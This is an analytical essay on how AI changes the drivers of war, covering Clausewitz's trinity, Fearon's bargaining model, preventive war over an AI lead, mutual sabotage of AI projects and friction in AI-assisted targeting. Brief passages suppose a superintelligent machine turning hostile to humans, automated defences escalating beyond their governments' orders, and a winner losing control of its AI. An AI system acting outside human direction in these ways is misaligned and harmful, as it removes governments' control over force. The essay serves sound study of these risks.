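# Stable and Changing Drivers of War in the Age of AI

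## The nature and the character of war

Most soldiers and defence scholars still work from the account of war in *On War*, which Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who had fought against Napoleon, left unfinished when he died in 1831. Clausewitz likened war to a large-scale duel, or a match between two wrestlers, in which each side uses physical force to make the other do its will. In his account, force is only the means. The aim comes from policy, meaning whatever the government or movement behind the fighting wants to achieve. Policy also limits the effort, since few aims are worth unlimited sacrifice.

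Three forces shape every war, in a mixture that Clausewitz called a "wondrous trinity". Modern writers shorten them to hostility, chance and purpose. Hostility is the hatred that makes people willing to kill and to go on killing. Chance covers what a commander cannot foresee, along with the skill and nerve that let a good one take advantage of it. Purpose is the rational part, which subordinates the fighting to policy. Antulio Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, stresses that Clausewitz also linked each force loosely to a part of society, with hostility belonging more to the people, chance more to the army and purpose more to the government. Clausewitz compared a sound theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, because the strength of each force differs from one war to the next.

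A campaign looks easier on paper than it is in practice because of what Clausewitz calls friction: errors, delays, fear and bad information. He compares it to the troubles of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening. At the second-to-last station the traveller finds no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to reach any miserable lodging. War multiplies such troubles. Fog hides the enemy or delays a report, rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and a battalion consists of individual men, even the least important of whom can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make all of it worse.

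### Nature, character and drivers

Strategists use this account to distinguish the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what makes something war: organised violence for a political purpose, under hostility and uncertainty. The character of war is how people fight in a given period, including their weapons, organisations and laws. Frank Hoffman, in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), describes this as the difference between what war is and how people fight it. Conscription, tanks, drones and the rules on whom a soldier may shoot all belong to the character of war.

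To estimate how likely a war is, analysts need more specific concepts than the nature and character of war. A driver of war is a factor that changes how likely a war is, how far it escalates or how many people it kills. Most drivers can be divided into a fixed relation and its changing inputs. A fixed relation is a causal rule that links inputs to war and has held through past changes in technology. A changing input is a quantity in that rule that AI can raise or lower, such as cost, warning time or the number of actors able to fight. For example, the less time a government has to check an alarm, the more likely it is to act on a false one, whether the alarm comes from a cavalry scout or a satellite. The rule is the same in both cases, but the time available to check the alarm differs.

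Catastrophic wars matter most for this kind of analysis. These are wars that kill at least tens of millions of people, including by nuclear or biological weapons. The Seven Years' War of 1756–63 falls far short of that threshold, even though it reached from North America to Bengal and bankrupted nearly every major state that fought in it.

Two kinds of AI system come up often in the debate. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. American forces used one, the Maven Smart System, in their 2026 air campaign against Iran. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The idea is older than AI, and Hoffman traces it to a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered towards the sound of ships. Such weapons can now take over more of a soldier's task, and in a wider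 range of surroundings.

### The case that nothing essential changes

In *How Has War Changed Since the End of the Cold War?*, the strategist Colin Gray (2005) argued that war has the same nature now as in the fifth century BC. If that nature altered, he wrote, "it would become something else". He considered danger, exertion, uncertainty, chance and the primacy of policy to be permanent. American planners of the time hoped that information technology would transform their military performance, and Gray thought that loose talk of war's changing nature encouraged expectations that were certain to be disappointed. He often cited Clausewitz's remark that few novelties in war come from inventions and most come from changes in society.

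History gives this view considerable support. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) sets out the evidence for it before rejecting it. The machine gun did not rule out attack, aircraft did not win wars without ground troops, and the atomic bomb did not make war obsolete, though writers had predicted all three. In Ukraine, drones now threaten anyone who moves near the front, yet the two armies have fought since 2022 over trenches and barbed wire, metre by metre, much as soldiers did on the Somme. This record is a reason to be wary of new claims that a technology will transform war. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because guns, aircraft and bombs changed how far and how hard people could strike, whereas a decision-support system helps choose whom to strike.

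In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2022) considers this difference and still argues for continuity. On the battlefield, he thinks, AI is one more tool. Landmines already act without a human decision, and what is new is that armies can automate more tasks, and more complex ones. A rigid system does only what its programmers told it to do, so an enemy who works out its rules can predict it. A more flexible system avoids this problem but makes more mistakes and leaves humans with less control. He therefore expects armies to give machines narrow jobs alongside people.

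The other half concerns command, where he concedes that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can affect how a commander thinks. He draws an analogy with chess, where the program AlphaZero combined known principles in ways nobody had tried and strong players used the new ideas in their own games. A planning system could likewise give a general new ideas, which the general would remain free to ignore. War's nature stays the same, Alloui-Cros writes, "as long as humans remain in control" and can accept or refuse what the machine proposes.

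This condition can fail or be only partly met. An officer who has the full right to refuse but only half a minute to do so has only limited control. Alloui-Cros was also writing about narrow systems, each built for a single kind of task, and his confidence that they were "severely limited" is less justified now that armed forces want general-purpose models.

Hoffman is harder to place. He ends on the side of continuity, but he finds considerable change in each element of the trinity. Under purpose, he expects fast attacks to push authority down to lower levels, and unmanned weapons to make war look like a small sacrifice to the leaders who start it. Under chance, he expects fewer errors from tired or frightened soldiers, but new ones from mechanical failures, algorithms that degrade or learn something their owners did not intend, and databases that an enemy has corrupted. Under hostility,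 automated propaganda can inflame or calm a population, while a public that sends robots to fight may lose interest in the fighting. He concludes that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways", but a page later he writes that politically directed violence will remain war's most enduring aspect.

The two statements seem contradictory unless the first is about how strong each element is and the second is about whether it is present at all. Hoffman seems to have seen this distinction, because he asks whether strategists have set too high a standard for a change of nature by requiring an element to vanish. His own assurance of continuity also holds only as long as humans direct wars, write the code and maintain the machines.

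### Elements that vary in strength

Clausewitz gives Gray little support on the question of degree. Echevarria examined two documents that Clausewitz drafted for himself and his fellow officers in 1812 and 1813, and found that Clausewitz explicitly wrote in both that the nature of war had changed. Clausewitz attributed the change to the French Revolution. Before 1789, by his account, kings fought cautiously over small stakes with soldiers pressed into service. The mass conscription of 1793 then put a whole citizenry at the disposal of the French state, and the citizens' enthusiasm let Napoleon risk more in battle and demand more in victory. In *On War*, Clausewitz calls the nature of war composite and variable. Echevarria concludes that usually only the character of war changes, but that its nature occasionally changes too.

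Gray counters that Clausewitz also wrote that all wars are things of the same nature. The text supports both men. Even its most famous image is disputed. In the standard English translation, war is a chameleon that slightly adapts its characteristics to each case, but Hoffman points out that the German refers to a change in its nature.

The historical evidence for the 1812 argument is weaker than the philological evidence. The contrast that persuaded Clausewitz was partly of his own making, because he made the wars before the Revolution sound more restrained than they were. Frederick the Great's history of the Seven Years' War, which Clausewitz could have read, puts the dead at some 853,000 across Europe. Echevarria notes that modern research suggests a lower figure for battle deaths, but the war was still far from restrained. War did change in the direction Clausewitz described for Prussia,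 whose leaders misread the change and lost their army in 1806. By 1813, after reforms that brought the public into the fighting, the state could field more than 260,000 troops. The three elements of the trinity were present in both years, but their strength had changed without any new weapon causing it.

In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Ares Simone Monzio Compagnoni (2023) answers Alloui-Cros in the same journal, *Military Strategy Magazine*, by considering an extreme case. He grants that existing AI leaves Clausewitz's theory intact, but asks what would happen to each element if a machine greatly exceeded human performance in almost every field and was also conscious, so that it could have intentions of its own.

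Chance would matter less, because a machine that knew nearly everything relevant and adjusted at once would suffer almost no friction compared with a human staff. Two such commanders might even work out the result of a battle in advance and agree to destroy their own forces accordingly, a sort of war by algebra that Clausewitz thought human passion made impossible. Policy could also matter less if governments acquired a superintelligent but unconscious system. Each side would know that the other's attacks would never let up and would have to answer in kind, so politicians would have less to do once the fighting had begun. Hostility might survive best, since a conscious machine that valued itself highly could see any human activity as a threat and live in a permanent state of something like fear. Compagnoni suggests that conflicts between such machines and humans might not count as wars, just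 as people do not wage war on cats.

All of this is speculation, as he acknowledges. His argument about friction is the weakest step. A machine might well make fewer mistakes than a human staff, but its opponent would be another machine trying to deceive it, and Hoffman had already argued that clashes between machines would produce their own surprises. The exercise does show that each element of the trinity depends on facts about the people who fight, such as how little they know, what they fear and how long they need to decide. AI well short of superintelligence could change those facts.

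### Changed humans and reluctant suppliers

De Roucy-Rochegonde starts from Clausewitz's view that war is an act of human will. If AI changes the humans who wage war, she reasons, it indirectly changes war too. In her account, sensors and software produce more information than an operator can absorb and leave less time to absorb it. The operator cannot see which pieces of intelligence led the system to select a target. Believing that the machine has processed more information than any person could, he tends to approve its choice. The "human in the loop" then keeps little more than a veto, and his will is reduced to confirming what the system proposes. Israeli officers, for example, had a few dozen seconds to validate each target proposed by a program called Lavender. Skills that people hand over to machines then weaken, as research on memory and navigation suggests. If the strike goes wrong,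 nobody can fully answer for it.

She also makes a moral argument. On an old view, which she takes partly from Albert Camus, soldiers may kill because they risk being killed themselves. She argues that robots take no such risk, so a force of robots lacks this justification and leaves no place for courage and honour.

This is a persuasive account of how control erodes, but it does not prove that war's nature has changed. Commanders have always signed orders relying on staff work they had no time to check, and the will Clausewitz meant belongs to governments and peoples at least as much as to the officer who approves a strike. De Roucy-Rochegonde also suggests that uncertainty is hard to reconcile with algorithmic planning, but her example of a school in Iran, bombed based on outdated intelligence, looks like ordinary friction.

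Her other argument is about who controls the means of force. Usually the state defines a need, industry builds the equipment and the armed forces use it. Since 2022, technology companies have moved much closer to the fighting. The head of Palantir, an American data-analysis firm, went to Kyiv that June to offer his services, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google soon followed. This gives suppliers leverage, and her main example is the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, over red lines on the military use of AI models. On 4 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to the national security of the United States. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that, whatever the outcome of the dispute, a private company had in practice vetoed a state's use of a military capability. She reasons that war can hardly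 be the continuation of policy by other means if the state needs a supplier's permission to use those means.

The case supports the narrower conclusion that a refusal of this kind takes a tool away from a government or makes it more expensive, but leaves the government to decide whether to fight and for what. The designation was itself an exercise of state power against the supplier. Dependence on outsiders is also not new, since the professional armies of early modern Europe needed banks to pay for them. But once a lender had handed over the money, he had little say in how a general used his guns, whereas a software company can set conditions on how its product is used and keep adding to them. The number of parties whose consent a government needs before it can use force is therefore a changing input, and AI may well increase it.

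### From a definition to a claim that evidence could overturn

Much of this disagreement is about what would count as a change in the nature of war, and on the constancy view nothing would. Gray calls his point both logical and empirical. The logical part follows from defining war as politically directed violence under uncertainty, since anything without those features is then not war. He applies the definition strictly. When other scholars described the civil wars of the 1990s as post-Clausewitzian, he replied that no war could be. But a claim that no event could contradict has no empirical part. It would be equally true whether a century had no great wars or three, so it can't help anyone predict which to expect.

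In Air University's review of Gray's later book, *The Future of Strategy*, the reviewer objects that the phrase "a violent, political contest of wills" describes war but does not offer a theory of it. A theory would be more like the Greek historian Thucydides' claim that wars arise from fear, honour and interest. Gray himself saw this fault in another scholar's idea that the way to peace is to build "security communities", which he dismissed as a tautology that restated the problem.

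Using this definition to estimate risk can be harmful. Compagnoni applies it to an AI that turns violent without any purpose of its own, and concludes that the result is "not war: it is an unnatural disaster". Suppose the automated defences of two navies set each other off and ten million people die before anyone can stop it. On a strict reading, these would not be war deaths, so they would not contradict the rule that policy directs war. They would still belong in any estimate of catastrophic risk.

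Analysts can fix this problem by stating what the constant element is supposed to cause. Echevarria reads Clausewitz as holding that governments escalate or hold back according to what they want and what they will sacrifice for it, rather than fighting escalating by itself. This is close to a causal claim, and a testable version is that a clash stays small when both governments want it to. An analyst could test this against border incidents and encounters at sea by recording what each government ordered, how long it had to decide, which responses machines launched without human approval, and whether the fighting went further than either government had ordered.

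To illustrate the test, suppose that fighting went beyond both governments' orders in two of 100 clashes under human control. If the same happens in about two of 100 comparable clashes with automated responses, the relation has held, and analysts can keep estimating escalation mainly from the political stakes. If it happens in fifteen, the relation has failed under those conditions, and the estimate needs a separate term for wars that nobody chose, whether or not this counts as a change in the nature of war.

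No war has yet settled whether policy controls escalation between powers with comparable AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde observes that none of the recent wars has set two such powers against each other, since Russia lags behind Ukraine's backers and Iran could not respond in kind. The closest substitutes are simulations, such as the nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne of King's College London has staged between language models. For now, the claim that policy controls escalation rests on wars in which people had hours or days to change their minds.

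## Political purpose and the failure of bargaining

Clausewitz's view that governments fight for political purposes explains what they want from a war, but not why they have to fight to get it. Two governments can want the same province and have good reason to share it, trade it or let the stronger one take most of it, because a war would kill people and destroy property that one of them could have kept. States quarrel far more often than they go to war, so a theory of political purpose has to explain why bargaining sometimes fails.

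Much of the later work on this question builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). James Fearon, a political scientist, set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others bear the costs. He thought both kinds were important, but he wanted to know how two governments that weigh costs and benefits sensibly could still end up fighting.

### The range of settlements

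In Fearon's simplest example, two people must divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each at least $31 is better for both than a fight.

The same reasoning works in general. Let the whole stake be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and suppose the winner takes everything. War costs A cA and costs B cB, in the same units as the stake. A can expect p - cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 - p - cB. Suppose a peaceful deal gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 - x. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p - cA, and B prefers it if x is less than p + cB. Any share for A between p - cA and p + cB is therefore better than war for both sides.

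This is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war. A change in A's chance of winning moves the range up or down but does not change its width. A weak state gets poor terms, but some terms are still better for both sides than fighting. The result needs only mild assumptions, mainly that the stake is divisible and that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival. Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception to the second assumption.

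This model measures each side's losses from war relative to what it hopes to gain, so the same damage counts for less when the prize is larger. AI can therefore lower these relative losses in two ways, by reducing the losses from using force or by making the prize larger. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), a Harvard study group expects autonomous weapons to let states project power cheaply and without a large mobilisation. Like Hoffman, the group thinks that fewer military deaths could make governments readier to use force, though how much casualties restrain them in practice is a separate empirical question.

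Suppose AI cuts each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.03. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.06 but does not disappear, so lower costs alone are not enough to make two well-informed governments fight. The narrower range does leave them less room for error when something else goes wrong.

### Disagreement about who would win

Bargaining often fails because both sides expect to do well. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.75, while B believes A's chance is only 0.5, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A will accept no share below 0.65. B expects 0.4 from a war, so it offers A at most 0.6, and they fight because no share satisfies both. If war cost each side 0.15 instead, A would accept 0.6 and B would offer as much as 0.65, so they could settle. Bargaining fails when the disagreement over A's chance of winning, here 0.25, is larger than the combined cost of war, which is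 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

Fearon thought that the disagreement needed explaining. Rational governments know that their estimates cannot both be right, and they could in principle compare what they know. But each has secrets and a reason to lie about them. A state that exaggerates its strength may get better terms, so it is hard for other states to tell an honest claim from a bluff.

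Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians held the Japanese forces in contempt, and the Japanese government was willing to compromise if Russia was too. But the Russians had no reason to believe any claim Japan made about its army's quality, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia defeat the plan. Fearon also proves a more general result for a simple game in which one side makes a single demand and the other accepts it or fights. With one technical restriction, letting the second side make costless announcements first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

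AI is likely to make such disagreements larger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of them are imprecise and often wrong. Two intelligence services could study the same rival and disagree widely about how much its AI adds to its military power.

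Forecasting AI breakthroughs is no easier. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) uses the prediction of protein structures as an example. In a regular scientific competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to about 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI program AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Generous and his colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, chose this example after the breakthrough, which makes such jumps look more common than they are. They also know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they add that any state with one would try to keep it secret, so a lack of public evidence should not reassure anyone.

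Cyberattacks can create a harder version of Japan's problem. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Suppose A has secretly broken into the network that directs B's air defences. A is then right to put its chance of winning at 0.75, and B's estimate of 0.5 is reasonable given what B knows. A could reveal the intrusion to get a better deal, but B would then repair the network and A would lose its advantage. Spies and hackers created such situations before AI, and AI systems that find software faults quickly could make them more common.

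Fearon doubted that secrets about military strength explain most of the disagreement. If they did, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this reasoning in an international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. Leaders' limited ability to interpret complicated evidence may explain more of it. AI analysis could help with interpretation, but it can't supply facts that the other side has successfully hidden.

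### AI as an aid to diplomacy

AI could plausibly make bargaining easier. Rendall and colleagues accept that very capable systems could provide information, help monitor arms control agreements, and avoid some of the emotional and cognitive errors that lead human leaders to misjudge each other. The Belfer Center group imagines future systems that predict the outcome of military engagements with extreme precision, and notes that militaries can already use early versions in war games. If A and B in the first example both accepted a forecast that A had a 0.6 chance of winning, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 would keep the peace.

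Getting both sides to accept the same forecast would be difficult. Each government would run its own system on its own secret information, so even two excellent systems could give different answers. Neither government would want to hand over that information. Publishing the forecast alone would be another announcement that a government could make without risk or sacrifice, and the other side would suspect it of publishing only favourable forecasts. Rendall and colleagues also expect AI to make deception easier, and worry about how leaders would cope with huge streams of AI-generated data in a crisis.

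Verification is more promising because it does not depend on taking a rival's word. It works best for facts that an inspector can check without learning how to defeat the weapon, such as the number of missile launchers at a base. A secret intrusion into an air-defence network cannot be checked this way. Large data centres may be easy enough to find for governments to monitor limits on them, but Rendall and colleagues expect this to become harder as better algorithms let developers build very powerful systems on widely available hardware.

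The Belfer Center group also argues that cheap, precise autonomous weapons make a state's threats more credible. This is partly right, since an opponent has less reason to doubt that the state can afford to carry them out. But cheap threats reveal less about how much a government cares about the dispute. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that mobilising troops is informative because the expense shows that a country is willing to pay for the outcome it wants. If threatening force costs almost nothing, a bluffing government can do it as easily as a serious one.

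Better information can even show a government that peace is impossible on terms it would accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. In the usual models of disagreement, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always prefer to buy the rival off. But British leaders, who had been uncertain about Hitler's aims for years and had made larger and larger concessions, became more confident as they learned more that he wanted more than they were willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

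Long civil wars are also hard to explain by a lack of information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, although fighters usually understand each other's abilities and determination well before then. Better intelligence from AI would do little to end such wars, or to prevent a war like the one that began in 1939. Better intelligence before that war might only have led Britain to fight sooner.

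### Power shifts and promises

Powell explains such cases as a commitment problem, in which a side cannot credibly promise that it will still keep a deal after it grows stronger. This problem can cause a war even between governments that fully agree about the odds of winning.

Suppose A would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.3 chance once B has finished arming. The stake is worth 1 in the present and 5 in the future, or 6 in total. A war today would settle the matter for good at a single cost of 0.1 to each side, so it would be worth 0.6 x 6 - 0.1 = 3.5 to A. Under peace, B can give A at most the whole present stake, worth 1. After the shift, B will concede at most A's expected winnings from a later war before costs, 5 x 0.3, plus the 0.1 that B saves by not fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 5 x 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.6 to A, so A does better by attacking now. The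 gap is wider in Fearon's version, where the stronger state sets the later terms and A would get only 2.4 from peace.

If A received a 0.6 share in every period, peace would be worth 3.6 to A and 2.4 to B, compared with 3.5 and 2.3 from war, so both would prefer peace. But once B was stronger, it could demand more, and A would have to give way. A knows this in advance, so it can't rely on B's promise to keep to the original split, even if B is sincere.

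Whether A attacks depends on the size of the shift and the cost of war. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, the best peace would be worth 3.6 and A would have no reason to attack. If war cost each side more than 0.55, even the fall to 0.3 would not make A fight. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) finds that in models of this kind, the declining power will hold back only if war would cost it enough.

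Powell finds that large and rapid shifts in power also explain wars in which attacking first brings a big advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first but only 0.35 if it waited to be attacked. If war does each side damage worth 0.1 of what is in dispute, the 0.3 advantage of striking first exceeds the combined damage of 0.2, and neither side can trust the other not to strike. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had already lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely to narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. A secret cyber intrusion adds to the danger because the intruder may need to use it before the other side finds it.

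The war of 1914 also illustrates the fear of a future shift in power. German leaders believed that Russia's army was growing dangerously strong. On Fearon's reading, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. For Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, that peace meant a more aggressive Russian policy in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint there, but nobody would have believed that it would keep the promise once it grew stronger. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one.

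Even an analyst who knew all these inputs could not say which crisis would end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. This is less of a problem for estimating risk than for writing history, because larger power shifts can raise the odds of war across many crises even if luck plays a large part in each one.

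### Preventive war over an AI lead

Some analysts believe that AI could cause the largest and fastest power shift yet. They expect AI systems to speed up AI research, with each generation helping build a better one, so that a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. The winner might then have a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way across every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. They call the worst outcome "trampling", in which the leading state threatens another country's survival.

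Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage through AI would make war more likely. States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power. The temptation to attack would be strongest if a government could see that its rival's AI was already improving itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China could already fight over its status.

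They also give good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders have no experience with AI far more capable than people and may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might fail to stop a rival's programme, and an attack on data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over an activity that looks harmless. The lead might also be smaller or shorter than people fear. Spies could steal the technology, and Fearon has argued more recently that even superhuman AI would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

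Suppose, in the worked example, that A isn't sure B's project will shift the balance. If it does, A's chance falls to 0.3 and the best peace is worth 2.6. If it doesn't, A's chance stays at 0.6 and the best peace is worth 4.1. War is still worth 3.5, so A should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 40% likely.

Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that a decisive AI advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to trample other countries. If the adversary thought each was 70% likely, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at about 34% and, in this example, would not attack. At 75% each, the chance would be about 42%, and it would attack. Small changes in what leaders believe could therefore determine whether they go to war.

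Nuclear weapons, by contrast, discourage war by making it far more destructive, but the fear of trampling weakens this effect. If A expected its chance of winning to fall to zero instead of 0.3, war would have to cost each side more than 1.3, rather than 0.55, before A preferred peace. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why experts who agree on the logic can still disagree widely about the risk. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

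Government behaviour up to 2026 gives some support to the low end. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superhuman AI. They also note that the American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd if it believes that the first country to build such AI will dominate the world. This evidence could soon be out of date. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way.

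### Reassurance and the threat of sabotage

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk by showing that it would not trample its rivals even if it could. A president could, for example, make promises publicly so that breaking them would damage the country's reputation. They compare this kind of reassurance to Cold War decisions to design American nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

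Such promises face the same commitment problem as B's promise in the example. A government that planned to exploit its lead would willingly make them, then break them once it was strong enough. A loss that seems large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. Its leaders could also change, or grow more aggressive as dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest therefore consider a second approach, foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible, whatever a later government wanted. These would be more convincing than promises, but the most effective ones may depend on technology that does not exist yet.

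Private companies complicate reassurance further, because a government might have to reassure its rivals about projects it does not control. Companies, rather than the American government, currently lead the effort to build such systems, but a rival may not see much difference. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

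Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a harsher solution in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which the threat of sabotage by rivals should deter any state from trying to gain AI dominance on its own. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage gives the declining state a third option besides war and accepting its decline. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* borrows the word "hassling" for costly actions like this that change how power shifts between two states. If sabotage kept A's chance at 0.6, the best peace would be worth 4.1 before the cost of the sabotage, and A would prefer that peace to war as long as the sabotage cost less than 0.6. If sabotage only limited the fall to 0.5, peace would be worth 3.6, and the sabotage would have to cost less than 0.1. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how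 well sabotage works.

Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would work well enough, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 response, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Rendall and colleagues report open disagreement about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme. If they could not, the next step would be to bomb data centres, which would again risk war with a nuclear power.

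It is also hard for a state to know when to act, because no obvious event marks the point at which a rival's AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. A state that acts early might attack an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits, it might be too late. The threat of sabotage makes the timing harder to judge because it gives every developer a reason to hide its most important work.

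Deterrence can also fail when nobody can confidently say who was responsible for an attack, as Generous and colleagues point out. A covert saboteur may escape retaliation, which makes sabotage more tempting. An accidental fire or software failure could also look like sabotage and lead to retaliation against an innocent state. The proposal probably describes what frightened governments would try, but it is much less clear that their attempts would produce stable deterrence unless the two sides also agreed on limits that each could check.

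### A new stake or an old kind of power shift

Fearon's remaining cause of war is a stake that the two sides cannot divide. He found this cause the least convincing, because most disputes involve several issues, and states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. An AI race may therefore not have an indivisible stake, even though only one country can be first. When a compromise is impossible, the reason is usually political. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, for example, nobody thought of letting two princes take turns as king.

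Powell argues that even when the stake is indivisible, both sides would prefer some agreements to fighting, because fighting is costly. The underlying problem is that they cannot commit to such an agreement. For instance, two states could toss a coin for a throne, but the loser might then fight anyway.

In principle, the benefits of AI are easier to divide than a throne. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that could jointly own one powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what the system should do, each may prefer to build its own, which could start an arms race that leaves both less time for safety. The paper calls for research on systems that suit joint ownership. Such systems could make agreement easier, but the commitment problem would remain because either partner might still copy the shared system and break away.

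AI more closely resembles strategic territory, which states value partly because it makes them stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the advantage to demand more. The Winter War followed, although both sides wanted to avoid it. Advanced chips and the factories that make them pose a similar problem, because a concession today could strengthen the other side in every later dispute. On this view, the relation between power shifts and war stays the same, but AI could make a shift larger and faster, and it makes it harder for either side to tell how far the shift has gone.

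The risk of losing control of AI does not fit the bargaining model, in which A suffers from B's rise only because B will use its new strength to demand more. Rendall and colleagues also worry that the winner of a race could lose control of its own AI, with disastrous results for everyone. A could then suffer even if B kept every promise. Assurances about B's intentions would not reduce this risk, so A would need evidence that B could control what it was building.

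Both sides have a reason to cooperate on AI safety, since B would suffer from such a failure too. Rendall and colleagues think joint research might succeed even if other agreements fail. But the two governments may judge the danger differently. A government that thinks a loss of control is likely and its rival is careless has a motive for sabotage or war that no share of the benefits would remove.

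## Friction in AI-assisted operations

A government that decides to fight still has to get its forces to do what it wants, and friction makes this harder. Clausewitz illustrates friction with a traveller who meets several kinds of it in one evening. At least six kinds matter in war: missing information, wrong information, delay, equipment failure, organisational confusion and enemy deception. AI reduces some of these and adds to others.

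The best evidence so far comes from the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets, and on the first day they destroyed a primary school.

### Cheaper prediction

To economists, prediction means filling in missing information from existing information. Forecasting rain is prediction, and so is labelling a shape in a satellite photograph as a missile launcher. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that machine learning makes prediction cheap, and that data and human judgement therefore become more valuable. Similarly, when bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter.

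Judgement here means deciding how much each outcome matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

Suppose, for example, that an army's records are right about 95% of the buildings it plans to bomb. If its staff can prepare 20 targets a day, an average of one strike a day hits the wrong target. If software lets them prepare 1,000, the average rises to 50. Raising the records' accuracy to 99% would prevent less than one wrong strike a day at the slower rate, but 40 at the faster one. Judgement also matters more, because somebody has to decide how certain the army must be before it strikes, and that decision now applies to 50 times as many strikes.

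In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay warns that AI's success in business may be a poor guide to how it will do in war. Businesses work within stable institutions, meaning the laws, technical standards and shared habits that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of many similar trips. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. People on the same side may not even agree on their goals.

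Lindsay tests this against eight conditions under which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say machine learning works well. Most are hard to meet in war. For example, the pattern a machine learns should not change quickly, so if AI speeds up war, it undermines its own performance. Armies most easily meet the condition that errors be tolerable, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, but errors are not tolerable with nuclear weapons or in a hostage rescue.

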